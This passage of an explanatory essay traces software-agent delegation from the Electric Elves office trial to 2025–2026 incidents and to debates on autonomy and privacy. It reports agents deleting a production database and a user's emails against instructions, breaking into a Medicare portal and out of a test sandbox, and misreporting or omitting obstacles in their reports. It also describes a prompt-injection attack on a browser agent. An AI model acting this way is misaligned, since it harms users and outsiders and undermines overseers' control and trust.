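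A trained model can recognize a risk that no programmer listed, which addresses the main gap in Weld and Etzioni's scheme. But it lacks their guarantee that the planner would never knowingly add a command that broke a constraint. A low failure rate in tests doesn't show what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation, a point OpenAI makes about its own results.

Companies therefore still impose limits from outside, much as Telescript did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a sandbox, a restricted environment that by default gives a coding agent no network access and lets it edit files only in the current project. Users can relax these restrictions. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it ran without the restrictions.

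Neither a sandbox nor a saved copy can recall an email that somebody has already read. For irreversible actions that affect other systems, *Parallax* recommends requiring a person's approval, which brings back the interruptions that delegation was supposed to reduce. Waghmare and Sufi applied their most complete set of rules to records of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and found that it would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A crude rule requiring approval before every change would have done so 1,895 times, so the detailed rules saved users no interruptions. They did catch all 29 harmful actions in recorded attacks, while the crude rule caught 18.

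## What happened when an office used agents for seven months

The debates of the 1990s drew on few trials in which people depended on agents for their ordinary work. Kasbah's users traded with play money for a day, and Kozierok and Maes used made-up users in their first tests. From June to December 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute let agents handle some of its everyday office tasks. The agents ran around the clock, except during repairs and improvements, and their mistakes wasted colleagues' time.

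*Electric Elves*, by Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, describes a system of the same name with about 15 agents. Nine of them each represented one person, and each of these was called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. The others did shared jobs, such as tracking visitors' flights and finding people with the right skills for a task.

Friday tracked its user's location using the user's calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS receiver outside it. If the user seemed likely to miss a meeting, Friday sent a message to the user's phone or handheld computer asking whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without the user. It then sent the answer to the other attendees' agents. Friday could also volunteer its user to give a talk, order lunch by faxing a restaurant and post the user's location on a web page.

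### Two decision trees and a five-minute limit

The first version of Friday learned from its user, as Maes's agents had. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) explain in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that it used decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a situation, in which each answer leads to another question or to a conclusion.

Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the first set of answers to build a decision tree for choosing an action, and the second set to build one for deciding whether to ask the user or act alone.

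Early tests went well, but the researchers soon found that Friday waited indefinitely for an answer when the second tree's output was to ask the user. Meanwhile, the other people arrived at the meeting room and wasted their time. The researchers therefore made Friday act on its own if the user did not answer within five minutes.

This helped, but once the agents were running all day they made some dramatic mistakes:

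- Milind Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the director of his division. It had drawn too broad a rule from the examples it had seen.
- David Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. He had not answered in time, so the five-minute limit forced the agent to choose, and it chose wrongly.
- One agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its rule correctly, but the rule ignored the growing nuisance to everybody else.
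- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give. It had again generalized from too few examples, and then the time limit expired.

More training might have corrected the bad rules, though Scerri and colleagues thought it would have required a very large amount of data. The time limit was a different kind of fault. If the user didn't reply in time, the decision went back to the agent, even when the agent had asked because it could not be trusted to decide. The decision trees also didn't account for how harmful a mistake would be. Maes's confidence figure didn't either, and she left it to users to set higher thresholds for riskier actions.

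### Weighing a delay against a mistake

Adjustable autonomy is a design in which an agent decides when to act alone and when to hand a decision to a person. Earlier researchers had suggested that an agent should hand over a decision when it was uncertain, when a mistake could do serious harm or when the user's answer was likely to be worth the interruption. Most of them assumed one agent and one user who would reply promptly. Eric Horvitz's calendar assistant LookOut, for example, could act, do nothing or start a dialogue, but it did not plan for a user who never replied.

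Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence. Friday could ask the user, take the decision back if no answer came, and postpone the meeting to buy time. They compared possible sequences by calculating the expected value of each. If Friday asks the user and takes the decision back at time *T*, and the quality of each side's decisions stays constant, the value is

$$\int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_u - W(t)]\,dt + [Q_a - W(T)]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

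Here *P*(*t*) describes how likely the user is to reply at time *t*, and *W*(*t*) is the harm from leaving the decision open until then. *Q<sub>u</sub>* and *Q<sub>a</sub>* are the expected quality of the user's decision and the agent's. The first part of the formula covers cases where the user replies in time, and the second covers the rest.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 50 points and Friday's own guess is worth 15 (both values are invented). The user is at a desk, where people in the trial took five minutes on average to reply. If the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long Friday has waited, there is a 63 per cent chance of one within five minutes.

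Friday asks five minutes before the meeting, when nobody is waiting yet, so *W* is zero. Asking and then holding off any guess until the meeting is due to start is worth 0.63 × 50 + 0.37 × 15, or about 37 points, compared with 15 for guessing at once.

If the user still hasn't replied when the meeting is due to start, Friday could postpone it by 15 minutes. Suppose this annoys two colleagues, which subtracts 4 points. The user now has a 95 per cent chance of replying before the new time, so postponing is worth 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 15 − 4, or about 44 points. The whole sequence is worth about 48. But if the meeting is a lecture and the room is full, postponing might subtract 40 points. Postponing would then be worth only about 8, and Friday would do better to guess.

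The model in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* gave these values for a small meeting in which the user was an active participant:

| Where the user was | Act alone | Wait for the user | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, then act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| At the meeting place | 14.8 | −200,000 | 39.2 | 39.1 |

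Waiting indefinitely scores so badly because the penalty for waiting grows exponentially in the model. A very long silence is unlikely, but its penalty would be large enough to outweigh the benefit of all the prompt replies. Delaying the meeting hardly helps when the user is in the office, since they will probably reply soon anyway. It makes things worse when the user is away, because people took about an hour to answer on a handheld computer, so a short delay would often end before they replied.

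To apply this in the office, Friday used a Markov decision process, a planning method that considers the events that might follow each action and finds the best action for every situation. A single meeting had 2,800 possible situations, which differed in things like the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. In an example from Chalupsky and colleagues, five minutes before the meeting, Friday asks the absent user what to do. It keeps waiting when the meeting is due to start. If the user still has not appeared five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by 15 minutes without permission. The researchers also penalized repeated delays so heavily that Friday could never delay a meeting four times.

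### Whose interests the agent served

The new Friday maximized the benefit to the team, which could differ from what its own user wanted. If colleagues were waiting, Friday could make a decision even though its user wanted another ten minutes to think. Human assistants make similar compromises, but Maes had usually described an agent as working for one person.

Scerri and colleagues varied the value assigned to co-workers' time in the model. As this value rose, Friday at first asked its user more often, but beyond a certain point it asked less. When the value was very high, Friday acted alone even though its decision was likely to be poor. It also stopped asking users whom it expected to take too long to reply. The person best placed to decide could therefore lose control by replying slowly, and this was most likely when a delay would do the most harm to other people.

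This is defensible for a meeting, because somebody has to tell the people in the room what is happening and a wrong guess does limited damage. It would be harder to defend if a wrong guess could do lasting harm. Friday's designers dealt with that by assigning a large penalty to serious mistakes, such as wrongly cancelling a meeting, but this safeguard depended on their setting the penalty correctly.

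### Seven months of meetings

The agents did not repeat any of the four mistakes after the redesign. Scerri and colleagues report that the remaining errors were usually small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. People in the group began to use the agents every day only after this change, so the agents' better judgement was probably a major reason people accepted them.

Chalupsky and colleagues report that the agents monitored 1,128 meetings and that the group rescheduled 285 of them, 230 automatically through the agents and 55 by hand. The journal article reports nearly 700 meetings over the same seven months, with most users having about half of theirs delayed or cancelled. Neither account explains the difference, so the exact rates are uncertain. In both, the agents made many changes alone and people still stepped in often.

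The agents also ran auctions to choose speakers for research meetings. Each bid recorded whether a person was able and willing to give the talk. The agents chose the speaker in six of eight auctions, once after only four people had bid. Another time they chose somebody who was listed as willing but not able. People took over the other two decisions because of exceptional circumstances, such as a visitor. Scerri and colleagues saw good reason to keep the group's leader involved, because choices that each made sense could still give the same person the job week after week.

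The group's members sent one another very few emails about being late and spent less time waiting in meeting rooms. Maes had wanted agents to take over this kind of small, repetitive work. But the researchers did not measure how many hours the agents saved, or how many it took to build and repair them.

### Rules the agent could not override

Better average decisions were not enough for some users. They wanted to be certain that Friday would leave particular decisions to them.

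The researchers responded by letting users add fixed constraints, which could forbid or require particular actions or situations. Some users forbade Friday to move a meeting to lunchtime. Others forbade it to act on its own in certain situations. For example, a user who always answered when in the office could require Friday to ask before acting when a meeting was due to start. Pynadath and Tambe presented these constraints in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2002) as a reply to Weld and Etzioni's call for safe agents.

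Friday applied the prohibitions first, then the requirements, and only then weighed the benefit to the team. If a user's rules left no allowable action in some situation, Friday also had to avoid any earlier action that might lead there. Pynadath and Tambe proved that their planning method obeyed the constraints.

As with Weld and Etzioni's planner, the proof covered the plan but not the accuracy of the agent's information. A rule that applies when the user is in the office does not help if Friday has the user's location wrong, and its information about that location was often uncertain.

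Scerri and colleagues collected all the users' constraints and found only ten distinct ones, and no single user was able or willing to provide that many. Together, the ten constraints removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the version of the planner the researchers tested. Users could therefore keep control of the few things they cared about and leave the rest to the agent. This fits Friedman and Nissenbaum's view that autonomy does not require a person to direct every step.

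### Privacy and office manners

Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) looked back on the trial in an article also called *Electric Elves* and drew lessons about privacy and social norms as well as adjustable autonomy.

The agents had to know where people were to predict whether they would be late. Users felt they had less privacy when an agent monitored their location and continually posted it on the web. They also worried about the security of the credit card numbers the agents used to pay for lunch. Norman had expected agents to threaten privacy, but his example was an agent hidden in mail. The office users were bothered even though they knew about the monitoring and benefited from it.

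Part of this loss was avoidable. Friday needed its user's location to manage a meeting, but it could have notified colleagues that the user would be 15 minutes late without showing them where the user was. The researchers published locations because it was convenient, and people did use the web page to find one another. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Microsoft planned a similar feature for Teams, which would use an office's Wi-Fi to show colleagues which building, or even which room, a person was in. Microsoft said the feature was not a monitoring tool.

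Some users also began arriving at meetings a minute or two early, in case their agents treated them as late and delayed the meeting. Lanier had warned that people would adapt themselves to their agents, and these users did, though for a practical reason.

The group ordered lunch through its agents so often that the owner of a local Subway noticed that "more and more computers are getting to order food". He said the business might have to think about marketing to them, which gives some support to Lanier's prediction about advertising.

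### The travel agents at DARPA

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had funded the project and liked the results enough to ask for a version for its own staff. The office agents depended on detailed information about their users' calendars. DARPA eventually received a version called the Travel Elves, which monitored people's trips instead.

Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond the elves*, write that at DARPA "things did not go exactly as planned", and they used the failures as a starting point for new research. Their subtitle, *Making intelligent agents intelligent*, suggests they thought the agents still had far to go.

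Some of the difficulties of relying on outside information were already clear at the institute. The Elves got flight times and restaurant details from public websites, using programs that looked for the data in a particular place on each page, so even a minor layout change could break them. Chalupsky and colleagues therefore taught the system what the data normally looked like. An address, for example, might start with a number followed by a capitalized word. If the results stopped matching the pattern, the system could detect the failure and try to find the data again. This helped when a site moved its data, but it would miss a wrong flight time in the usual format.

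### How much the trial can support

Ten people used the office system heavily, and most were researchers. They included Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, who built it and reported on it. They understood why an agent might do something odd, and they could repair it. The untrained users whom Maes most wanted to help would have had neither advantage and might have given up after the first cancelled meeting.

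Within those limits, the trial supports Maes's claim that people will delegate everyday tasks to an agent and become comfortable with it. Scerri and colleagues attribute this comfort to the absence of catastrophic decisions. Comfort on that basis falls short of Norman's second condition, that people should feel reassured because they understand what the agent is doing. A user could be comfortable with Friday without being able to follow a plan for 2,800 situations.

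The early failures also support Norman's first condition, that the design must actually keep things under control. Friday had asked its users which decisions it could make alone, yet it still cancelled the wrong meetings. Their permission was a poor safeguard when the agent applied it to cases they had not considered, or when a timer overrode it. The later agents had a better way to estimate the harm their decisions could cause and some rules they could not break, which was close to what Weld and Etzioni had recommended.

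The trial could not settle Maes's disagreement with Shneiderman about whether people needed agents at all. Shneiderman had asked researchers to measure real people doing real tasks, which the Elves' users were, but the trial had no comparison group. A shared calendar with a button for telling everyone "I'm running 15 minutes late" might have prevented much of the same waiting without tracking anyone's movements around the building.

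## Whether people keep control of what they delegate today

At worst, a mistake by the Electric Elves meant a lost meeting. By 2025 ordinary customers could let an agent change a company's live database, and by 2026 agents had broken into other organizations' computers without anyone asking them to. Maes kept her agents away from tasks where a mistake could do serious harm. Many developers no longer take that precaution, so her disagreement with Shneiderman now concerns deleted records and security breaches as well as badly sorted mail.

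### A database, an inbox and a government portal

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building a program with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), but it deleted his production database, which held live data.

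The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself, and that he suspected the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. The company's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began separating customers' live databases from their development databases automatically, and started building a mode in which the agent could plan but not change live code.

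Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, and that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced a screenshot in which she asks the agent what it is doing while it issues commands to trash her old mail. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover them.

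The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue blamed the problem on the size of her real inbox. To make room for so much mail, the agent had condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction.

On 19 June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI researchers broke into an Australian government website. The researchers had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test, and it lacked the safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program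 files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. But the company took almost two months to notice the breach, which it found in August while reviewing billions of past runs. It took another month to report the breach, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It emailed a public inbox for security tips, where staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the message a day and a half later. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports 84 days between the breach and the notice. The agency had to confirm the weakness and secure the portal, and the government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had broken the law.

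### Lost instructions, overreach and manipulation

Yue's instruction was clear, but it was only a sentence in a conversation, and the agent could lose it. Weld and Etzioni would have built such a rule into the planner. A modern equivalent would be to give the agent permission to read mail but not to delete it. The agent then could not have deleted Yue's messages even if it had lost her instruction.

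The Medicare agent was still following its instructions to look for figures on medicine when it broke into the server, which nobody had authorized it to do. ITPro reports a similar case that OpenAI admitted in July, in which agents broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, explained that OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability. Reminding an agent of its task does not prevent this kind of failure, because the agent is already pursuing the task. The people in charge have to limit the methods it can use, for example by cutting the test environment off from other organizations' computers.

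Lemkin's agent probably belongs with these cases, since it acted against a direct order. But it may have misunderstood what the order covered. Its later explanation would be weak evidence either way, because the agent was wrong about the rollback.

An outsider can also take over an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent reads and treats as an instruction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers showed in 2025 that a hostile web page could contain commands that Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, might carry out. A clearer request from the user would not have helped, because the harmful instruction came from somebody else.

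Yue's case also shows a weakness in Maes's plan to let trust grow with experience. Yue did roughly what Maes had recommended, but she could not learn from her test inbox how the agent would handle a much larger one, because the fault appeared only when the agent had too much to read. Maes's mail agent could at least signal an unfamiliar situation, since its confidence dropped when it had seen few similar cases.

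Services Australia had delegated nothing to the agent and could not have approved or interrupted anything it did. It was in the same position as the website owners whom Koster tried to protect from robots in 1994. Even perfect control by users over their agents protects outsiders only as far as the users care about them.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers better evidence of how people ordinarily supervise agents than accidents do. Much of that evidence comes from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for people who had reached 750.

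Norman predicted that users would want to know everything at first and would later find full reports annoying. The approval figures fit his forecast fairly well. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something needs correcting. That is compatible with Norman's forecast, although he did not predict the increase in interruptions.

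There are other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Anthropic also counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who used it this heavily may have been more willing to use automatic approval from the beginning.

People also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent were because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic did not publish these reasons separately for new and experienced users, so the figures do not show whether experience made people better at catching errors.

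Some tasks are also easier to watch than others. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for most people to watch. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly twice as long as in October. Anthropic also studied businesses that build their own agents on its models. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, which are harder to follow. The company cautions that its classifier tended to overstate human involvement.

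A person may interrupt an agent too late to stop an action that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of actions in this business traffic were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions in its sample of almost a million, though some may have been simulated, since Anthropic could not always distinguish tests from real work.

Claude Code also supervises itself to some extent by stopping to ask questions. It stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The Elves' designers had also wanted Friday to judge when to consult its user. This depends on the agent recognizing when it needs help, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

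### Why approval rates prove little

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Claude Code's users approved 93 per cent of its permission requests. *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate*, an article from August 2026, gives a higher figure in its title and calls confirmation dialogs "rubber stamps".

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A careful user rejects those ten and 20 harmless requests they don't want. A careless user rejects 30 at random. Both have approved 97 per cent of the requests, but the careless user has probably approved all ten harmful ones.

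A better measure is how many harmful requests people reject. When Yan's participants had to approve each action, they still allowed about two in five of those that went beyond the assistant's task, though they may have welcomed some of them. Permission requests therefore seem much less protective than they look, even when they are left on.

### When the agent's report leaves something out

Users who no longer approve each step rely more on what the agent tells them. If Lemkin had believed his agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover.

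OpenAI found a milder form of the problem in its own tests. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying system card, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes them as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

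Suppose a manager asks for the total sales of 12 branches, and the agent cannot find the file for one of them. If it adds up the other 11 and reports the total without mentioning the missing branch, the manager has no reason to interrupt it or check the log. The manager may then set next year's budget from a wrong figure, even though the agent deleted nothing and stayed within its permissions. An undo command won't help until somebody discovers the omission.

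OpenAI substantially reduced such omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. It had gone further with an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, by deciding not to release it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that Astra had become better at complex tasks but worse at keeping to users' limits and less reliable at explaining what it had done. It could continue a task or use outside tools without permission.

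Greater ability does not always make a model harder to control. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI did release, was more capable than GPT-6 Sol but failed fewer safety tests for computer use (4.3 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent). Customers still can't count on this, because a new model is sometimes no easier to control than the last.

### Stopping an agent and reading its log

A user who cannot rely on an agent's own report needs a separate record of its actions and a way to stop it. Staufer and colleagues looked for both in the public documentation of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, administrators could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment,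 which may make them hesitate to stop a single misbehaving agent.

Staufer and colleagues reviewed documentation and did not test the stop buttons, so a documented control may not work, and an undocumented one may still exist. Yue had a more practical problem, because she was holding a phone when she needed to be at the computer. An agent with access to someone's mail needs a stop signal that is as independent of the agent as the one that stopped the Xerox worm was of the worm.

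Logging was patchier. Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, and six only summarized their reasoning. The documentation for twelve showed either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a usage limit. For many business platforms, it was unclear whether a customer could inspect an individual run. Judging by this survey, many users could not count on the complete record Norman thought they would want.

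Products also differed in when they asked for permission. Three command-line agents required confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments, and five agents offered a mode for watching critical actions live. Two browser agents, Comet and Browser Use, gave the user no easy way to intervene between the request and the result. HubSpot's agents required approval by default, but a business could set them to run in the background without approval whenever some event occurred, such as a change in a customer's record.

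Only four companies sent Staufer and colleagues substantive corrections or comments. Of the 30 agents in the survey, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and only Claude Code had public information on all eight safety topics. Customers will therefore find it difficult to compare how well they can control different products.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face concluded that developers should not build the most independent agents at all. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argued that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control. They distinguished five levels according to what the AI model decides. The examples with mail are added here for illustration:

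| Level | What the model decides | Example with mail |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarizes a message |
| Router | Which path the program takes | Marks a message urgent or not, which determines where it goes |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Chooses to forward a message, and to whom |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and whether to continue | Works through the inbox until it is finished |
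| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own program to reorganize the mail |

At each successive level, the user decides less in advance and has fewer chances to catch a mistake before the program acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that agents could be useful, and thought those at the middle levels might offer a better balance of benefit and risk as long as people kept some control. They cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems. A fully autonomous system might have responded before anyone could check.

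Coding agents are very popular, and many already write and run new code. At the highest level of autonomy, the one Mitchell and colleagues objected to, agents do this outside constraints set by people, but a user can remove some of those constraints with a single setting. Staufer and colleagues use a different scale, based on the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Somebody who turns on automatic approval in Claude Code goes from approver to observer, although the program's abilities stay the same. A rule against full autonomy would therefore have to cover how people set up and use an agent as well as what developers build.

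Anthropic cites Mitchell and colleagues, and its recommendations amount to an indirect reply. It argues that a requirement to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that people need to be able to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. It also thinks current models can handle more independence than users give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The figures also do not show that the employees succeeded because they intervened less, since the models and the product were improving over the same months.

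Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, meaning the harm that could follow if something went wrong. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. This supports a reasonable objection to Mitchell and colleagues that the danger depends heavily on what an agent can access. An agent that can write and run any code inside a sealed test environment may do less harm than a simple router that sets the order in which a doctor sees patients.

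But these scores compare different tasks, so Mitchell and colleagues could accept them and still argue that any given task becomes riskier when an agent does it with less supervision. An agent retrieving medical records would presumably be more dangerous if it scored 8 for autonomy. Developers may be giving agents more freedom mainly where little can go wrong, which would be sensible but would also make autonomy look safer than it is.

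Anthropic's argument is persuasive against making people approve every step, given how much Yan's participants let through, but it is less persuasive as a defence of agents in general because it depends on somebody being able to intervene. OpenAI's staff did not notice the Medicare breach for almost two months, and Yue noticed within minutes but could not stop the agent from where she was. Wider delegation is easier to justify for products that have a reliable stop control, a complete log and no access to anything the user can't risk losing. The evidence Staufer and colleagues collected suggests that customers often cannot tell whether a product meets the first two conditions.

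### Measuring the harm of delegated tasks

The most useful evidence would be the rate of harm per delegated task with and without approval steps, but neither side has it. Researchers could randomly assign the same kinds of task to agents that must ask before risky actions and to agents that need not ask. They would record how much damage each group did, how much of it people could repair, and how much time the approvals took. People also delete databases by mistake, so a third group should do the work by hand for comparison, as Shneiderman's demand for measurement implies.

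Existing tests give partial evidence on whether people keep control of what they delegate. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized transactions less often under a policy of asking for confirmation, though the situations were deliberately difficult. In another simulation, which used more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as another of its models. This comparison relied on automatic monitoring and does not show how often either model would harm a real user, or how much approval steps would help.

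Serious harm is probably rare, so a convincing trial would have to be very large. If one task in 10,000 caused serious harm and approval steps halved that rate, researchers would need about 470,000 tasks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With 54,000 in each group, they would expect about five harmful tasks without approvals and three with them, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

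A large developer has enough users for such a study, since Anthropic's included a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Finding out how each task ended would be harder. Anthropic could see that a user interrupted, but not whether an unnoticed error caused trouble a month later. Researchers would also have to look for harm to outsiders, since users may never hear about it.

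## Whether a useful agent must cost its user privacy

A mail agent has to read its user's mail to sort it, and it sorts better with a record of what the user did with earlier messages. In general, an agent serves its user better the more information it has about that person, but that information could also be used against them. In a 1994 *Wired* column archived by Elon University, Nicholas Negroponte wrote that enough butlers and maids had testified against former employers to show that "our most trusted agents, by definition, know the most about us".

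Users can lose control of this information in three ways. The company that supplies the agent can collect it. The agent can reveal it while doing its job, as the Electric Elves did when they posted people's locations on the web. An outsider can also use an agent to obtain it.

In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Norman imagined mail messages containing hidden agents that would search the recipient's records and send confidential information back to the sender. He had already seen a demonstration of a harmless version, which asked permission before searching the recipient's address book. But he pointed out that a dishonest program could ask permission for one thing and do another.

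Norman thought privacy also mattered to people who had done nothing wrong. White lies make social life smoother, and people were getting unlisted telephone numbers because they wanted peace. An agent that truthfully told every caller's agent that its user was free on Saturday would make it much harder to turn down a dinner invitation politely.

### Firefly's profiles

Firefly, the company Maes had helped to found, had to store its members' tastes to recommend music and films to them. Firefly told the US Federal Trade Commission in 1997 that it also asked new members for their age, birth date, gender and zip code, but did not require a name or postal address. Members could change or delete what was in their profiles. Firefly used the profiles to choose advertisements as well as recommendations, but promised to share members' tastes with its partners only in aggregate.

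This was valuable to advertisers. Firefly's director of communications told Salon (1997) that the company could reach Midwestern men who liked athletic activities and the band R.E.M. and wanted to buy T-shirts. The advertiser would not learn who these men were. Two leading privacy groups rated Firefly's policies highly. The company said it had issued 3 million "passports", its name for members' packets of data.

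Dan Jaye complained on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, that Firefly's passports required an email address. He did not consider anyone identified by a real email address to be anonymous, though he thought Firefly otherwise did an excellent job of informing its members.

John Brockman of Edge raised a broader objection with Maes. Her laboratory was doing pure research, he said, but companies with something to sell would run the agents that people used. Those companies would soon be selling customers' phone numbers and medical profiles, and government agencies would get the data without a subpoena. Maes replied that the information belonged to the user, who should decide who saw it. When Brockman suggested that this was naive, she pointed to a proposed technical standard.

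Hensley, Metral and colleagues had submitted the idea to the W3C that June in *Proposal for an Open Profiling Standard* (1997). Three of the five authors worked at Firefly. As Maes described it, the browser would store the user's profile, and a website would have to list the items it was requesting. The user could then refuse, or agree if the site offered something worthwhile in return.

Donna Hoffman, a marketing professor at Vanderbilt University, told Salon that it was "a bit silly" to call this a privacy standard. She thought the companies had standardized the collection of consumer data without giving people a real choice. By Maes's account, users did have a choice because they could refuse any request. But if a site turned away people who refused, they could protect their data only by giving up the service.

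In a survey of 9,300 consumers that Firefly cited, 27 per cent said they gave false information on registration forms. Salon noted that Firefly therefore had a commercial reason to take privacy seriously, because false answers would ruin its database.

Firefly served both its members and its advertisers. Dowling (2003), in *Intelligent agents in an e-literate society*, observed that the word "agent" suggests an obedient servant, although many human agents, such as estate agents, must balance the interests of more than one party. The company behind an agent can also change. Microsoft (1998) announced in April that it would buy Firefly, which it called a "privacy technology leader", so members who had trusted a small firm from MIT would now have to trust one of the largest software companies in the world.

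One businessman who heard Maes present her ideas wanted to be able to shut his agent off and to check it from time to time for sensitive information, so that his privacy would not depend on the company's good intentions. According to Elon University, he recalled that Richard Nixon had expected only himself and distant historians to hear his Oval Office tapes.

### What the florist needs to know

In April 1999, the Dutch data protection authority and its counterpart in Ontario published a more systematic answer, *Intelligent Software Agents* (Borking, van Eck and Siepel, 1999). The report treats the user's profile as the core of the privacy risk and examines how an agent might use it on a simple errand.

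Mr Jones tells his agent to order flowers for his mother-in-law, Mrs Smith. The agent needs to know the occasion, the budget, her address and whether she is allergic to any flowers. It also needs to know how well the two of them get on, because that affects how much to spend. To find out which flowers she likes, it may contact Mrs Smith's own agent. If her agent can read Mr Jones's profile, she may discover that he dislikes her.

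Borking and colleagues separated the errand into steps and asked what each one required. The agent can compare florists without revealing any personal data. To choose a bouquet, it has to reveal the occasion and Mrs Smith's preferences. The florist needs her address and the message for the card only when the agent places the order. Even the payment could be anonymous, if a bank issued electronic money that it could not trace to the person who spent it.

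To enforce such limits, they proposed a filter called the Identity Protector, which would control when a system could connect data to a named person. It could go in either of two places:

- Between the user and the agent, it would limit what the agent could record. This would suit someone who rented an agent from a company and did not trust the company with a full profile.
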